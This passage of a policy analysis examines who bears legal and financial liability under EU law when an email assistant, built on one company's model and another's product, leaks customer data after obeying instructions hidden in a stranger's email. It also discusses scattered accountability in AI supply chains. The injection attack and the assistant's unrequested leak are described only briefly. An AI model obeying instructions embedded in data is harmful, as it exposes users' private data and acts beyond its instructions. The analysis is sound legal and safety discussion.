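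The customer can seek compensation from C for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a leak does not by itself prove that it was inadequate. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear that the data will be misused can count as damage. C would have to explain why it gave an assistant access to both customers' records and strangers' emails. C might argue that it relied on a reputable supplier, but it is unclear how far that would help.

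B is liable if it broke the rules for processors or acted against C's instructions. The assistant did something C never asked for, so the customer could argue that B had processed the data without instructions. B could reply that it had never chosen to do so and that a criminal had misused its product. The GDPR was not written for software that takes instructions from the data it processes, and courts have not clearly decided which argument is right.

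A's legal responsibility depends on how it supplies the model, so two customers who suffer the same leak from the same model could have different claims against A. If B sends the emails to A's servers, A must secure the emails, and B is responsible to C for A's failures. If B runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, A never handles the customer's data and probably owes the customer nothing under the GDPR, even though A's model obeyed the stranger.

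Contracts determine how the companies divide the cost. Suppose C pays B €5 a month for each of 200 employees, or €12,000 a year, and the contract limits B's liability to one year's fees. If the leak costs C €40,000 in legal advice, notices to customers and compensation, C can recover at most €12,000 from B and must bear at least €28,000 itself. B may have accepted a similar limit from A. C could therefore bear the largest share of the cost, even though it probably knows less than A or B about how the model works.

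The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, may require B to report an attack to the authorities. The Act's duty to report vulnerabilities has taken effect, according to Morrison Foerster. Microsoft's public records for EchoLeak and SearchLeak suggest that the industry already treats such flaws as vulnerabilities.

### Does accountability get lost in the supply chain?

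Some researchers argue that dividing the work among many companies scatters accountability. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe AI products as the joint result of companies connected by flows of data. Each company can see its own suppliers and customers but little beyond them, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". In the example, C may not know that A exists. The paper also notes that a few large companies supply the models and computing that many others depend on, which lets those suppliers set the terms.

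For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI. Many thought it wasn't their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. The maker of a general-purpose component could say that its harms depended on later use, while someone using the component could say that its internal workings were the maker's responsibility. So few interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a risk can go unexamined even when everyone does their own job well.

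Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, extend the argument to testing. They imagine a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and the system adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a database. Another company's service classifies this as a crisis, a language model writes a reply to match, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Testing each component separately might find nothing wrong. Neumann and Singh call this build-up of effects a cascade and want auditors to examine how the components interact as well as the components themselves. The effect of hidden instructions in the GAP tests gives some support for this.

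The opposing view is that the law already establishes who is responsible, and that victims mainly lack evidence. Moffatt did not need to know who had built the chatbot. The leaked data has a controller under the GDPR, and product liability lets a victim claim from any company responsible for the defect. X and xAI each had a part in Grok's images, and a Dutch court issued orders against both. The directive's introduction mentions the difficulty of gathering evidence as technology becomes more complex, and its rules on disclosure and presumptions address that problem.

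This is convincing for physical injury and damaged property, where the victim does not have to work out which company made the mistake, but less convincing for data leaks and financial losses. In those cases, the model maker may owe the victim nothing, and contracts further down the chain may leave most of the cost with a small business that could not have prevented the attack. Better evidence would not change either outcome. Neumann and Singh are concerned that nobody may test the whole product beforehand. Assigning the cost afterwards does not guarantee that anyone will, although a company that expects to pay has a reason to test.

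The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive for some of these other harms, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament have since called for its return. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. The new product liability rules already cover that kind of harm. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and use AI.

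The withdrawn proposal would have helped the travel agency's customer only a little. The customer could more easily have proved that a company's carelessness caused the damage, including damage that product liability does not cover. But the proposal's rule on disclosing evidence applied only to high-risk systems, which do not include email assistants.
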